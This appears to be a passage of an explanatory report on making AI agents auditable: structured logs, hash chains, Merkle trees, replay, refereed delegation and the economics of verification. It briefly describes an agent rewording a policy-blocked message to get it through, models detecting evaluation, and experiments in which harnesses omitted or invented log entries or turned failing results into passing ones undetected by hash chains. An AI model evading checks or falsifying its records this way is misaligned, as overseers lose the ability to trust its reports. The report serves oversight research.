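# Investment in Auditability: Logging, Reproducibility, Sandboxing and Provenance as Means of Governing AI

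## What auditability means and which measures provide it

A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for people to reconstruct and judge its behaviour. Financial auditors and air-crash investigators have long relied on auditability. It has become a practical concern in artificial intelligence with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, databases or a command line. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it.

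Suppose an employee asks a firm's document-handling agent to send a draft contract to the firm's outside lawyer. The agent searches the address book, picks an entry and sends the file. The next day, a stranger at another company writes back to ask why he received it. The firm now has to say what happened, whether the agent broke the firm's policy, and who or what was responsible. *Auditable Agents*, a position paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), describes a similar case, adapted here, in which an agent reads customer records and then emails information it should not have disclosed. The paper argues that for most deployed agent systems, none of these three questions can be answered confidently.

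An AI model may email a file to the wrong person on an employee's behalf for several reasons. The employee may have typed an ambiguous name, or the address book may have held an outdated entry. The model may have made the address up. A document the model read may have contained a planted instruction to send files elsewhere, an attack called prompt injection. The company that supplies the model may have changed it overnight. Each explanation puts a different party at fault, but the email looks the same in every case.

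### Auditing, auditability and accountability

Nian and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this goal achievable. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. In the email case, the auditing that starts on Wednesday is possible only if the system was already auditable on Tuesday.

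Other writers define the terms more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with whole AI companies and describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Both definitions are compatible with the narrower one, but a firm with one misdirected email needs the narrower one because its dispute concerns a single run.

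According to Nian and colleagues, a finished verdict on that run would contain the action, its context, a finding of compliance or violation, the responsible component or chain of components, and some guarantee that nobody has tampered with the supporting record. People tend to forget the context. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different message, a policy check blocked it, and the agent then reworded the message and obtained an employee's approval. If the log recorded only the final send, the run would look compliant. An auditor who could see the blocked attempt would want to know whether the agent had evaded the rule.

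Whether an auditor can determine compliance also depends on the kind of rule. A program can check a rule such as "No file leaves the firm without an employee's prior approval" against a record, provided that the record has a field for approvals. Without that field the verdict is undecidable, meaning that an auditor cannot tell from the surviving records whether anyone broke the rule. For a rule such as "The agent must not disclose sensitive information", someone has to judge what is sensitive. Nian and colleagues confine their framework to checkable rules and leave the others as an open problem. That is a serious restriction, since much of what firms care about is covered by rules that require judgement.

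Testing before release is one of several activities that are easy to confuse with auditing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests mostly happen in controlled settings, that AI outputs typically vary even when the input is identical, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Even a very good test would establish only that the agent usually picks the right address, not what it did on Tuesday.

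Monitoring takes place after release. Rao and colleagues define it broadly, as any measurement of a system in at least partial working operation, whether continuous or not. A monitor might alert the firm that its agent had begun writing to unfamiliar domains. This helps someone notice a problem and may leave data that an auditor can use, but a chart of outgoing mail does not show who approved a particular message. Blocking dangerous actions as they happen is a separate measure that prevents some harm, but someone must still account for the messages that got through.

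Verma and colleagues also distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available, and explainability means that people can understand its decisions. An investigator can establish that the agent sent the contract to the wrong address without approval and still not know why the model used that address. Conversely, a full account of the model's inner workings would not show whether a human had approved the action.

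### Detection, adjudication and operating cost

Detection means noticing that a failure has occurred, and it is better the sooner it happens. In the example, the firm did not notice the failure. A stranger did the next morning, and he might just as well have deleted the message. Adjudication means deciding from evidence what happened, whether the agent or anyone else broke a rule, and which party or component was responsible. Operating cost covers the latency a measure adds, the computing, storage and staff time it uses, and the loss of function and privacy it causes.

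It is useful to consider these outcomes separately, because a measure can improve one and do nothing for another. An alert on unfamiliar addresses improves detection but does little to establish fault. Protecting a log against later alteration would not have caught the email any sooner, and is valuable only when somebody disputes the log. Logging can also reduce privacy, because a log that stores every attachment in full holds a second copy of the contract in a place where more people may be able to read it. Nian and colleagues concede that thorough records can conflict with data-minimisation rules like those in European privacy law.

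In this report, a failure is *locally checkable* when someone with the records of one run can confirm it and find where it occurred, without trusting the operator's account or re-examining the whole system. The misdirected email is locally checkable if the records of its run show the intended recipient, the address in the sent message and the step where they diverged. In the best-known audit of an algorithm, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Verma and colleagues recount that the study reported systemic bias against defendants of colour. Such bias is not locally checkable, because the pattern exists only across many defendants' files and nobody could have confirmed it from one.

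The measures described below have limited reach. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction error", which is examining one component or a simplified unit and treating that as enough to assess a whole system or organisation. A firm could use its logs to explain every misdirected email and still be running an agent that should never have had access to contracts.

### Tool calls, weights, hashes and signatures

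A language model on its own produces only text. An agent can act because software around the model detects *tool calls*, which are pieces of text in an agreed format that name a function and its inputs. For example, a tool call might name a function that sends email and give the address and attachment. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. If the engineers have left no other route, all of the agent's effects on the outside world pass through tool calls, so these are the natural place to record what the agent does.

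The model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine its output for a given input. Models with different weights are different models, even if they are sold under the same name, and may choose different addresses. An *inference server* loads the weights and computes answers to requests. The model's supplier often runs this server and uses the same machines to serve many customers. The firm in the example may therefore have no direct way of knowing which weights produced the answer to its request on Tuesday.

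A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any length by a standard procedure. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. Engineers use hashes to make edits to logs detectable. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find that it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

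Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can edit an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint so that the chain matches again. A *digital signature* helps prevent this. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. Nian and colleagues rank logs on a scale from unprotected, through append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries) and hash-chained, to signed, which an outsider can check without relying on the original system. Their scale doesn't cover who holds the key. A firm that signs its log with its own key can also sign a rewritten one, unless it has already given a copy or a recent fingerprint to somebody else.

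Hashes and signatures protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not its *completeness*, meaning that it contains every relevant event. If the agent's software never wrote an entry for the blocked first attempt, the chain will still verify. A signed entry can also be false. This is why an *independent record*, written by a system that the agent does not control, matters. In the example, the firm's mail gateway keeps its own list of outgoing messages, which an investigator can compare with the agent's log.

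### The measures

The table sets out seven measures, each with a question about the misdirected email that it helps to answer.

| Measure | What it involves | Question about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Structured logging | The system writes an entry for each action in fixed fields, such as time, tool, inputs, result and approval, so that a third party can test a rule against it | Which address did the agent give to the mail tool, which file did it attach, and did anyone approve the message? |
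| Version pinning | The operator fixes and records the exact model, prompts, tools and settings | Had anything changed since the agent last sent a file to this lawyer correctly? |
| Deterministic inference | The inference server gives bit-identical results for the same input and settings | Does this model, given this input, always choose the wrong address? |
| Replay | An investigator reconstructs the run from its records, or repeats it | At which step did the wrong address first appear, and does it disappear if the address book is corrected? |
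| Sandboxing | The operator confines the agent to an environment that limits the files, networks and programs it can reach | Could the contract have left the firm by any route other than the mail tool? |
| Privilege separation | Engineers divide permissions so that no component holds more than its task needs | Which component had permission to write to outside addresses, and who granted it? |
| Provenance attestation | A supplier signs a statement about where data, a model or software came from and how it was made | Did the firm run the model and the mail tool that it had approved, or some other version? |

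These measures depend on one another. Replaying a run requires a log of its inputs, including what the address book returned at the time, since the entry may have changed by Wednesday. Without pinned versions, an investigator may repeat the run on a different model and learn nothing about the one that failed. Deterministic inference can't replace the recorded inputs, but it makes a repeated run much stronger evidence. If the output can vary between attempts, a correct address on the second attempt does not rule out a model error on the first.

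Engineers usually adopt sandboxing and privilege separation to prevent harm, but these measures also help investigators by reducing the number of possible explanations. If only one component could write to outside addresses, the investigator has one set of records to examine rather than twenty. Provenance attestation also helps partly by ruling out explanations, such as a swapped model or a counterfeit mail tool, though a genuine model from a reputable supplier can still pick the wrong address.

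Nian and colleagues sort the available work by when it happens. Before deployment, an engineer can scan the code and notice that the email function writes no log. While the agent runs, a checkpoint between the model and its tools can hold a message for approval and record the decision in the same step. Afterwards, an investigator has only the records that survive and cannot add a field that nobody captured. Most spending on auditability therefore comes before anyone knows which failure it will be needed for.

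### From algorithmic accountability to agents

The concern is older than agents. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) credits a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos, on how journalists might investigate algorithms that affect people's lives, with popularizing the phrase "algorithmic accountability". Later researchers mostly studied machine learning in settings such as courts and policing, and they usually proposed making decisions transparent and explainable. Some looked beyond the algorithm. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed recording the chain of inputs to a decision and the effects that follow from it, across systems made of other systems, which is close to what the firm in the example needs. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019) used the term "auditability technologies" for methods that let third parties challenge a model's operation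 and outcome.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, January 2020) set out an end-to-end framework for organisations to audit their own development of algorithms. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021) set out the idea of reviewability. Verma and colleagues summarise reviewability as combining rigorous technical and organisational documentation with system logs that give the context of a system's use.

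The closest predecessor of this catalogue is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), a report that grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. The report argued that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies kept to them. As a remedy it proposed *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. It sorted the means of supporting such claims into institutions (such as outside audits and the sharing of incidents), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as secure chips). It also treated reproducible results as a way for outsiders to check claims about a system.

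*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* reported that AI systems lacked traceable logs of their design, development and operation. It cited the flight data recorders on commercial aircraft and IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard that many industries require, and recommended that standards bodies develop equivalent requirements for safety-critical AI. Security specialists already had a suitable test of whether a record is sufficient. NIST's glossary of security terms defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, but one of its definitions of *audit trail* requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. A firm can easily have an audit log that does not meet this requirement.

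Agents changed the problem of auditing in two ways. First, an agent's email goes straight out, whereas a risk score in a courtroom passes through a judge before it affects anyone. Second, an agent's action often comes at the end of a chain that runs from a user through the agent and a third-party add-on to an outside service, so the component that sent the message may not have caused the mistake. Nian and colleagues use this second point to answer the objection that better-behaved models will make auditing less important. They reply that many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals, and that even a perfectly well-behaved model would remain unauditable in a badly recorded system. The reply is convincing, but their paper does not demonstrate a complete audit of a deployed system from the first record to the verdict, and its supporting evidence comes from tools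 they built themselves.

### Governance levers

Brundage and colleagues noted in a 2020 footnote that verification is not enough by itself, because some important claims are hard to verify and bodies such as governments and standards organisations still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. A *governance lever* is a means by which someone with power over a firm, such as a regulator, court, buyer, insurer or funder, can get it to build the measures in the table.

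Each can influence the firm with the misdirected email in a different way. A regulator can require logs, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, and a court can order the firm to produce them. A large customer can refuse to sign without a right to inspect records, an insurer can make cover depend on them, and a funder can pay for tools that no single firm would develop. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, demand that leading AI companies selling to the state carry explicit insurance cover, and write auditing requirements into public purchasing. They also ask governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on auditability.

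They also worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. Logging could too, because a firm can meet a bare duty to keep logs with a log that omits approvals. A policy must apply to the right party as well. A duty on the firm that sent the email may produce a good record of the tool call, but if the model's supplier runs the inference server, only the supplier can keep the weights fixed or make the run repeatable.

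## Formal results on what a record can prove

If a firm logs every email its agent sends but not the approvals, it may be unable to tell whether the misdirected contract broke its policy. Nian and colleagues formalize this observation in a small result based on their account of what a verdict contains.

### The five parts of a verdict

A verdict can be written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each of the five parts depends on a different property of the system, called a dimension of auditability.

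| Part | Dimension | What an auditor can measure | How it could fail for the misdirected contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of necessary fields that survive for each | The log has an entry for the email but no recipient |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; total size of the gaps | The log omits a blocked first attempt |
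| ν, the finding | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay from violation to finding | The log has no field for approvals |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain | The log names the mail tool but not the add-on that supplied the address |
| σ, the guarantee | Evidence integrity | Level of protection; time it takes to verify the record | An administrator could have edited the recipient without trace |

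Actions have two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can mention every action and still be nearly useless. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one: time, tool, recipient, attachment and result. If the log holds only the time and tool for each call, its coverage is 10/10, or 1, but its fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4. Phases also have two measures, because a log that covers nine out of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

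A run counts as auditable, for a given set of rules, when its measures meet thresholds that the deploying firm chooses. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing them, so a firm can use the definition to find what its log lacks but not to decide how much is enough. They concede they have no formal proof that the five dimensions are complete. They argue informally that any proposed sixth dimension either reduces to one of the five, as timeliness does, or limits how a firm may collect evidence, as privacy does.

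### One absent field

To decide whether a firm followed the rule that no file may leave without an employee's prior approval, an auditor needs several fields, including the destination, the attachment, the approver, and the times of approval and sending. The proposition is that if a required field is missing from every relevant entry, the auditor cannot decide from that record whether the firm followed the rule.

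An auditor can decide a rule only if the relevant entries, taken together, contain every field the rule requires. If none of those entries has an approver, the auditor cannot decide a rule that requires one.

This is why more entries with the same fields do not help. The union grows only when an entry contributes a new kind of field, so ten thousand more entries with a time, a destination and an attachment leave it unchanged. The firm needs one more field in its log, or another system's record that has that field, and either must be in place before the run.

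Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep. It follows almost immediately from their definition of "decidable", which is stricter than necessary. If a rule requires both a permitted destination and an approval, a record that shows a forbidden destination proves a violation, whoever approved the message. For a rule like this, a record with a missing field cannot prove compliance but may still prove a violation.

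### Claims about many actions

Firms usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework from single actions to such claims. A claim is auditable when it specifies four elements: the policy and its version; the actions and period it covers; the records that would settle it, each with a named writer and obtainable by the auditor; and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao and colleagues adapt this list from professional assurance work, in which practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. An auditor can reject "our agent is safe" without examining any logs, because it specifies none of the four elements.

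The firm's promise also fails as originally worded. Zhao and colleagues rewrite it to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must fall within a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. The evidence consists of three logs, one each written by the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

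The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed to the policy. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

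Zhao and colleagues follow a constructed case through five states of evidence. This report adapts the case to the firm with the misdirected contract. At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration does not show which emails were sent, so the claim about March is undecidable.

In the second state, the auditor has all three logs for an earlier email to the outside lawyer. The agent's log names a grant, the authorization server recorded an employee's approval of that grant just before the email went out, and the gateway delivered a file with the same hash to the same address. That email complied with the policy, but the claim about the whole month stays open until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

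The misdirected contract is an example of the third state. The agent's log shows that an employee clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but it names no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery to the stranger, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for that address and file. Together, these two records contradict the claim, however many other emails were in order. The click does not change this, because the policy requires a grant and the click is only an event in the agent's own interface.

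In the fourth state, the agent's entry for another email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the authorization server's log for that hour during a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log may have contained one, so the verdict on this email is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake.

In the fifth state, an agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Which of these happened remains undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

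### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A typical formula for a hash chain appears in a design for auditing software on other people's computers, which Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, presented at a systems conference. Haeberlen and colleagues give each entry a sequence number s, a type t, some content c and a hash h:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ H(cᵢ)), with h₀ = 0

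Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Suppose entry 41 records the contract email. To hide a later change to the address, someone must recompute every hash from entry 41 onwards, which changes the last hash in the log. Anyone outside the firm who holds a signed copy of the original last hash can then expose the edit. In the 2010 design, every message a machine sends carries such a signed hash, called an authenticator, so recipients collect commitments to the log's contents that the machine's owner cannot retract.

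A chain is slow for checking a single entry. To show that entry 41 belongs to a log of a million entries, given only the latest hash, the firm has to hand over something for each of the later entries. A *Merkle tree* shortens the proof:

1. Hash every entry.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Repeat with the results until a single hash, the root, is left.

In a log of eight entries, the first round of pairing produces four hashes, the second produces two, and the third produces the root. Suppose an outsider holds the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The firm supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The outsider hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three supplied hashes in order, and checks that the final result equals the root.

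The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The outsider also sees none of the other entries, which is useful when the log contains other clients' records.

Nian and colleagues use a scale of protection from 0 to 3, and at every level an insider has some way to change the entry for the contract email.

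| Level | Protection | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change the address and leave no trace |
| 1 | Append-only | Change the content of the entry, since no hash binds it to the others |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Change the entry and recompute all later hashes, if no outsider holds an earlier one |
| 3 | Signed | Sign a rewritten log, given the key, if no outsider holds an earlier copy |

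A firm cannot retroactively increase what a log can prove. If it signs Tuesday's log on Friday, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since Friday.

### Why a signed log can omit an event

At all four levels, the agent's software could have left the email out when it wrote the log. Zhao and colleagues prove that no seal can make up for this, under a model with the following assumptions. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave actions out, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.

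Two different histories of March can produce the same agent log. In the first, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, each under a valid grant. In the second, it also sent email *c* without a grant and left *c* out of its log. An auditor who has only this log would be wrong to answer "supported" in the second history or "contradicted" in the first, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable". The hashes and signatures verify in both histories, so they don't help the auditor distinguish them.

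Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim from this argument. The first is coverage, meaning that independent evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, for instance by showing that a gateway would have recorded it. The second is authorization, meaning that independent records must show that a person approved the specific recipient and file. If the approval appears only in the agent's log, or omits the recipient, the same records fit a history in which nobody approved that email. The third is that an auditor must establish completeness separately from integrity. All three are necessary, but Zhao and colleagues do not claim they are sufficient. Contradicting a claim is much easier, since one violating email and a complete log of grants are enough.

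In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the same result from an experiment with real agent software. They studied *harnesses*, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf and also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness falsify the log while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also kept a ledger of the traffic between harness and model, recorded outside the harness, and comparing it with the log exposed all 28 falsifications.

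The invented sentences also show how much Zhao and colleagues assume. If an agent's log may contain invented entries, an entry no longer proves that the agent did anything, and even establishing a contradiction would require an independent record of who sent the email.

Records can also omit events when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model made several, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified and found that refusals for this reason or one other had left gaps in the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with one model, although the logs looked complete and orderly.

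In their most careful test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and a single operator ran them all, so the figures may not carry over to long or messy deployments.

### Re-running a logged execution

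An auditor can rerun software on its logged inputs as well as read the log. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) does this for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other computer can request the log, feed the logged inputs to a reference copy of the program, and compare its outputs with those in the log.

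In one illustration, a server has ten units of storage to lend. Its log shows that it lent five units and then, before getting them back, granted a request for eight. Given the same two requests, the reference program lends five units and keeps the second request waiting because only five are left. The mismatch proves that the server broke the protocol, and a third party can repeat the check without trusting the accuser.

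PeerReview eventually detects any fault that affects a correct computer and links it to the computer responsible. A correct computer can always refute a false accusation. These guarantees assume that correct programs are deterministic, that each computer has a signing key tied to one identity, that messages eventually arrive, and that every computer has at least one correct computer regularly checking it. A computer that merely ignores a message can be suspected but not proven faulty, because the message may be late.

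A programmer has to build PeerReview into an application to use it. Haeberlen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2010 by running unmodified software inside a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software. A monitor underneath the virtual machine logs messages and events such as timer interrupts, which would otherwise make two runs differ. A machine counts as correct if a reference machine, starting in the same state and receiving the same network inputs, can produce the same network outputs.

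The auditor does not have to trust the machine's owner or even the monitor. If the owner edits the log, it no longer matches the authenticators the auditor has collected. If he leaves the log of a faulty run unedited, the replay fails because no correct run produces the same messages. Haeberlen and colleagues tested the design on 26 cheats for the online game Counterstrike and detected all of them without knowing in advance how they worked, though the design lowered the frame rate by 13%.

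The game suits the method well because every player agrees on the reference copy and an auditor can replay the whole log. For long computations, an auditor may replay only some segments. An error in an unchecked segment can then permanently change the machine's state, and the later segments will still replay perfectly.

The firm with the misdirected contract could use replay to check whether the agent's software had followed its code. If the model's answer arrived over the network from a supplier, replay would not test the model, because it takes incoming messages as given. PeerReview has the same limitation. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that a faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and that detecting this would take other evidence, such as readings from nearby stations.

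### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Checking the model's answer requires repeating the supplier's computation, and the firm may not have the hardware to do that. *Refereed delegation* lets a weak computer settle a dispute between strong ones. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the original protocol, by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and adapts it to neural networks.

A client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if their outputs agree. If the outputs differ, the two computations must have first diverged at some step, which a referee, who may be the client, can find by repeated halving. Suppose the job has 1,048,576 steps. The referee asks both providers for a hash of their state after step 524,288. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee halves the remaining steps in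 the same way until, after 20 rounds, only one is left. The providers agree on the state before that step but not on the state after it, so the referee carries out the step and sees which provider was wrong.

The client gets the correct output as long as one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of the providers to be honest. Cryptographic proofs can establish correctness without a second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

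Verde replaces the halving with larger cuts. The providers send hashes of fewer than 100 checkpoints at once, and the referee picks the first interval in which they disagree. The providers then re-run that interval with finer checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. Within that step they compare hashes for each operator, such as one matrix multiplication. The first operator on which they differ decides the case:

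- If they disagree about how the operator fits into the network, the referee consults the model that the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. For a value from the last checkpoint, only the honest provider can supply a valid Merkle proof.
- If they disagree about the output, the referee has to compute the operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

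The providers choose how much to store. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they re-run less than 6% of the training in a dispute and store a few hundred gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters. With 100, they re-run about 1% and store a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues say the method extends directly to inference, which the firm would need it to cover.

All of these results depend on determinism. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore return different outputs, and the referee would wrongly find one of them in error. Arun and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of the operations. Replay has the same weakness, since a correct program that behaves differently when rerun looks faulty.

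The guarantee also fails if all the providers are dishonest, and the referee then accepts a wrong output. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers who are unlikely to collude or share a data centre. Even with an honest provider, the guarantee does not cover whether the answer was good. If both providers return the stranger's address, the firm learns that the supplier ran the computation correctly and that the mistake lay in the model or its input.

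### Meaning, intent and unrecorded events

All these methods check behaviour against a written specification, so anything the specification allows will pass. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this in terms of the letter and the spirit of the law. In a shared storage system where users may declare any contribution, a user who declares zero breaks no rule, so no audit will expose him. If the rules set a minimum, an audit can expose anyone who contributes less.

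The rewritten claim about March has a similar gap. It covers only emails with attachments, so an agent could paste the contract into the body of an unapproved email without contradicting it. That email would still break the firm's original promise that a person approves every external email. A record also cannot prove that an agent followed rules that require judgement, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer". The firm could check for a list of banned client names instead, but an agent could obey that rule and still describe a client clearly enough to identify them.

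Zhao and colleagues' argument from two histories also applies to human intent. In one history the employee read the address before approving the email, and in the other he approved it without looking. Each of the three logs is the same in both histories. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that neither a confirmation nor a grant can show what an approver understood.

Some events still appear in no record. A gateway helps only if the agent cannot send anything around it, and Zhao and colleagues concede that reconciling logs cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. The firm has to close off the other paths beforehand. Dai and colleagues did this in their 84 most tightly controlled runs by confining the harness to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

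Even there, the ledger had gaps. The output of the last tool in a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger held only the exit code of the program that produced it. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made a harness change a failing result into a passing one before it reached the model. The ledger of model traffic then contained the same false result as the log, but exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

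An operator could still rewrite the ledger itself. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the controlled runs and found no differences, but a firm whose provider keeps no copies could not make this check.

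## Economic models of spending on auditability

An independent ledger costs money to run, and someone has to compare it with the agent's log. The firm with the misdirected contract would pay for all of this, but much of the benefit would go to others. Its clients' contracts would be less likely to leak, and other firms could copy whatever it learned about why agents pick wrong addresses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that companies will therefore spend too little on *verification*, which means checking both an agent's output and the process behind it, including the model version, tools, permissions and execution traces. Spending on auditability is part of this, and it makes the rest cheaper because reviewers finish sooner when they have a good log.

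### Why firms check too little

In the model, many companies deploy agents, and each chooses how much effort *v* to put into verification. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The companies' combined effort increases the share of agents' work that people can afford to check. Unchecked work causes harm, and each company bears only a fraction θ of that harm. A company adds effort until the cost of a little more equals θ times the harm it would prevent. A planner who counted everyone's losses would use θ = 1, so any company with a smaller θ puts in too little effort. A company's effort approaches zero as θ does.

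In a simple example with invented numbers, effort *v* costs v²/2 and prevents harm worth 10v. A firm that bears 30% of the harm maximises 3v − v²/2, so it chooses v = 3. Society would maximise 10v − v²/2 and choose v = 10. The net benefit to society is 30 − 4.5 = 25.5 at the firm's choice and 100 − 50 = 50 at the best one, so society loses 24.5. The firm has no reason to raise its effort to 10 on its own, since it would spend 50 to save itself 30.

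If effort costs cv²/2, where *c* is the unit cost of checking, the firm chooses v = 10θ/c. It therefore checks more when it bears more of the harm or when checking gets cheaper.

| Firm's share of harm (θ) | Unit cost (c) | Firm's effort | Best effort | Net benefit at firm's effort | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 6 | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 6 | 20 | 51 | 49 |
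| 60% | 0.5 | 12 | 20 | 84 | 16 |

Doubling the firm's share and halving the unit cost both raise effort from 3 to 6. The larger share reduces the loss to 8. Cheaper checking brings society a larger total gain, but it also doubles the best effort, so the loss grows to 49 and the firm still does only 30% of the checking that would be worthwhile. The example leaves out the cost of developing the cheaper method and assumes that there is always more harm to prevent.

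Catalini and colleagues describe the same two levers in terms of a budget. A firm checks a task only if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend. If finding out who approved an email takes a lawyer four hours at $200 an hour, a firm with a budget of $300 won't do it. A log with an approval field might cut the time to half an hour and the cost to $100. Liability raises the budget. In their model, the budget also rises with the number of agents, because the firm is exposed to more failures, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what their users want.

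In this model, companies bear too little of the harm because liability is weak and because of spillovers such as shared tools and precedents. The formula combines both causes in θ, but full liability would remove only the first. A firm that paid for all the harm its own agents did would still gain nothing when a rival copied its log format, so some under-investment would remain. This is one argument for public funding of shared tools.

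Buyers could correct part of the problem by paying more for checked work, but only if they can recognise it. Otherwise the result is a lemons market, in which bad products drive out good ones. Suppose a checked service costs 70 to supply and is worth 100 to buyers, while an unchecked one costs 40 and is worth 60. If half the services on sale are checked and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most 80. At that price, suppliers make 10 on checked work and 40 on unchecked work, so some stop checking. Once fewer than a quarter of services are checked, buyers will pay less than 70 and checked suppliers lose money on every sale. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues expect credible provenance records to command a higher price.

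Most of this argument is untested. Catalini and colleagues present the under-investment model as a sketch and leave its full treatment to a later version. They do not estimate how much harm companies bear, how quickly the cost of checking rises, or how budgets respond to liability. The experiments by Haeberlen and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues give better evidence that suitable records let an auditor find failures, but neither group tested whether a firm would pay for such checks.

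### Contracts that check only some cases

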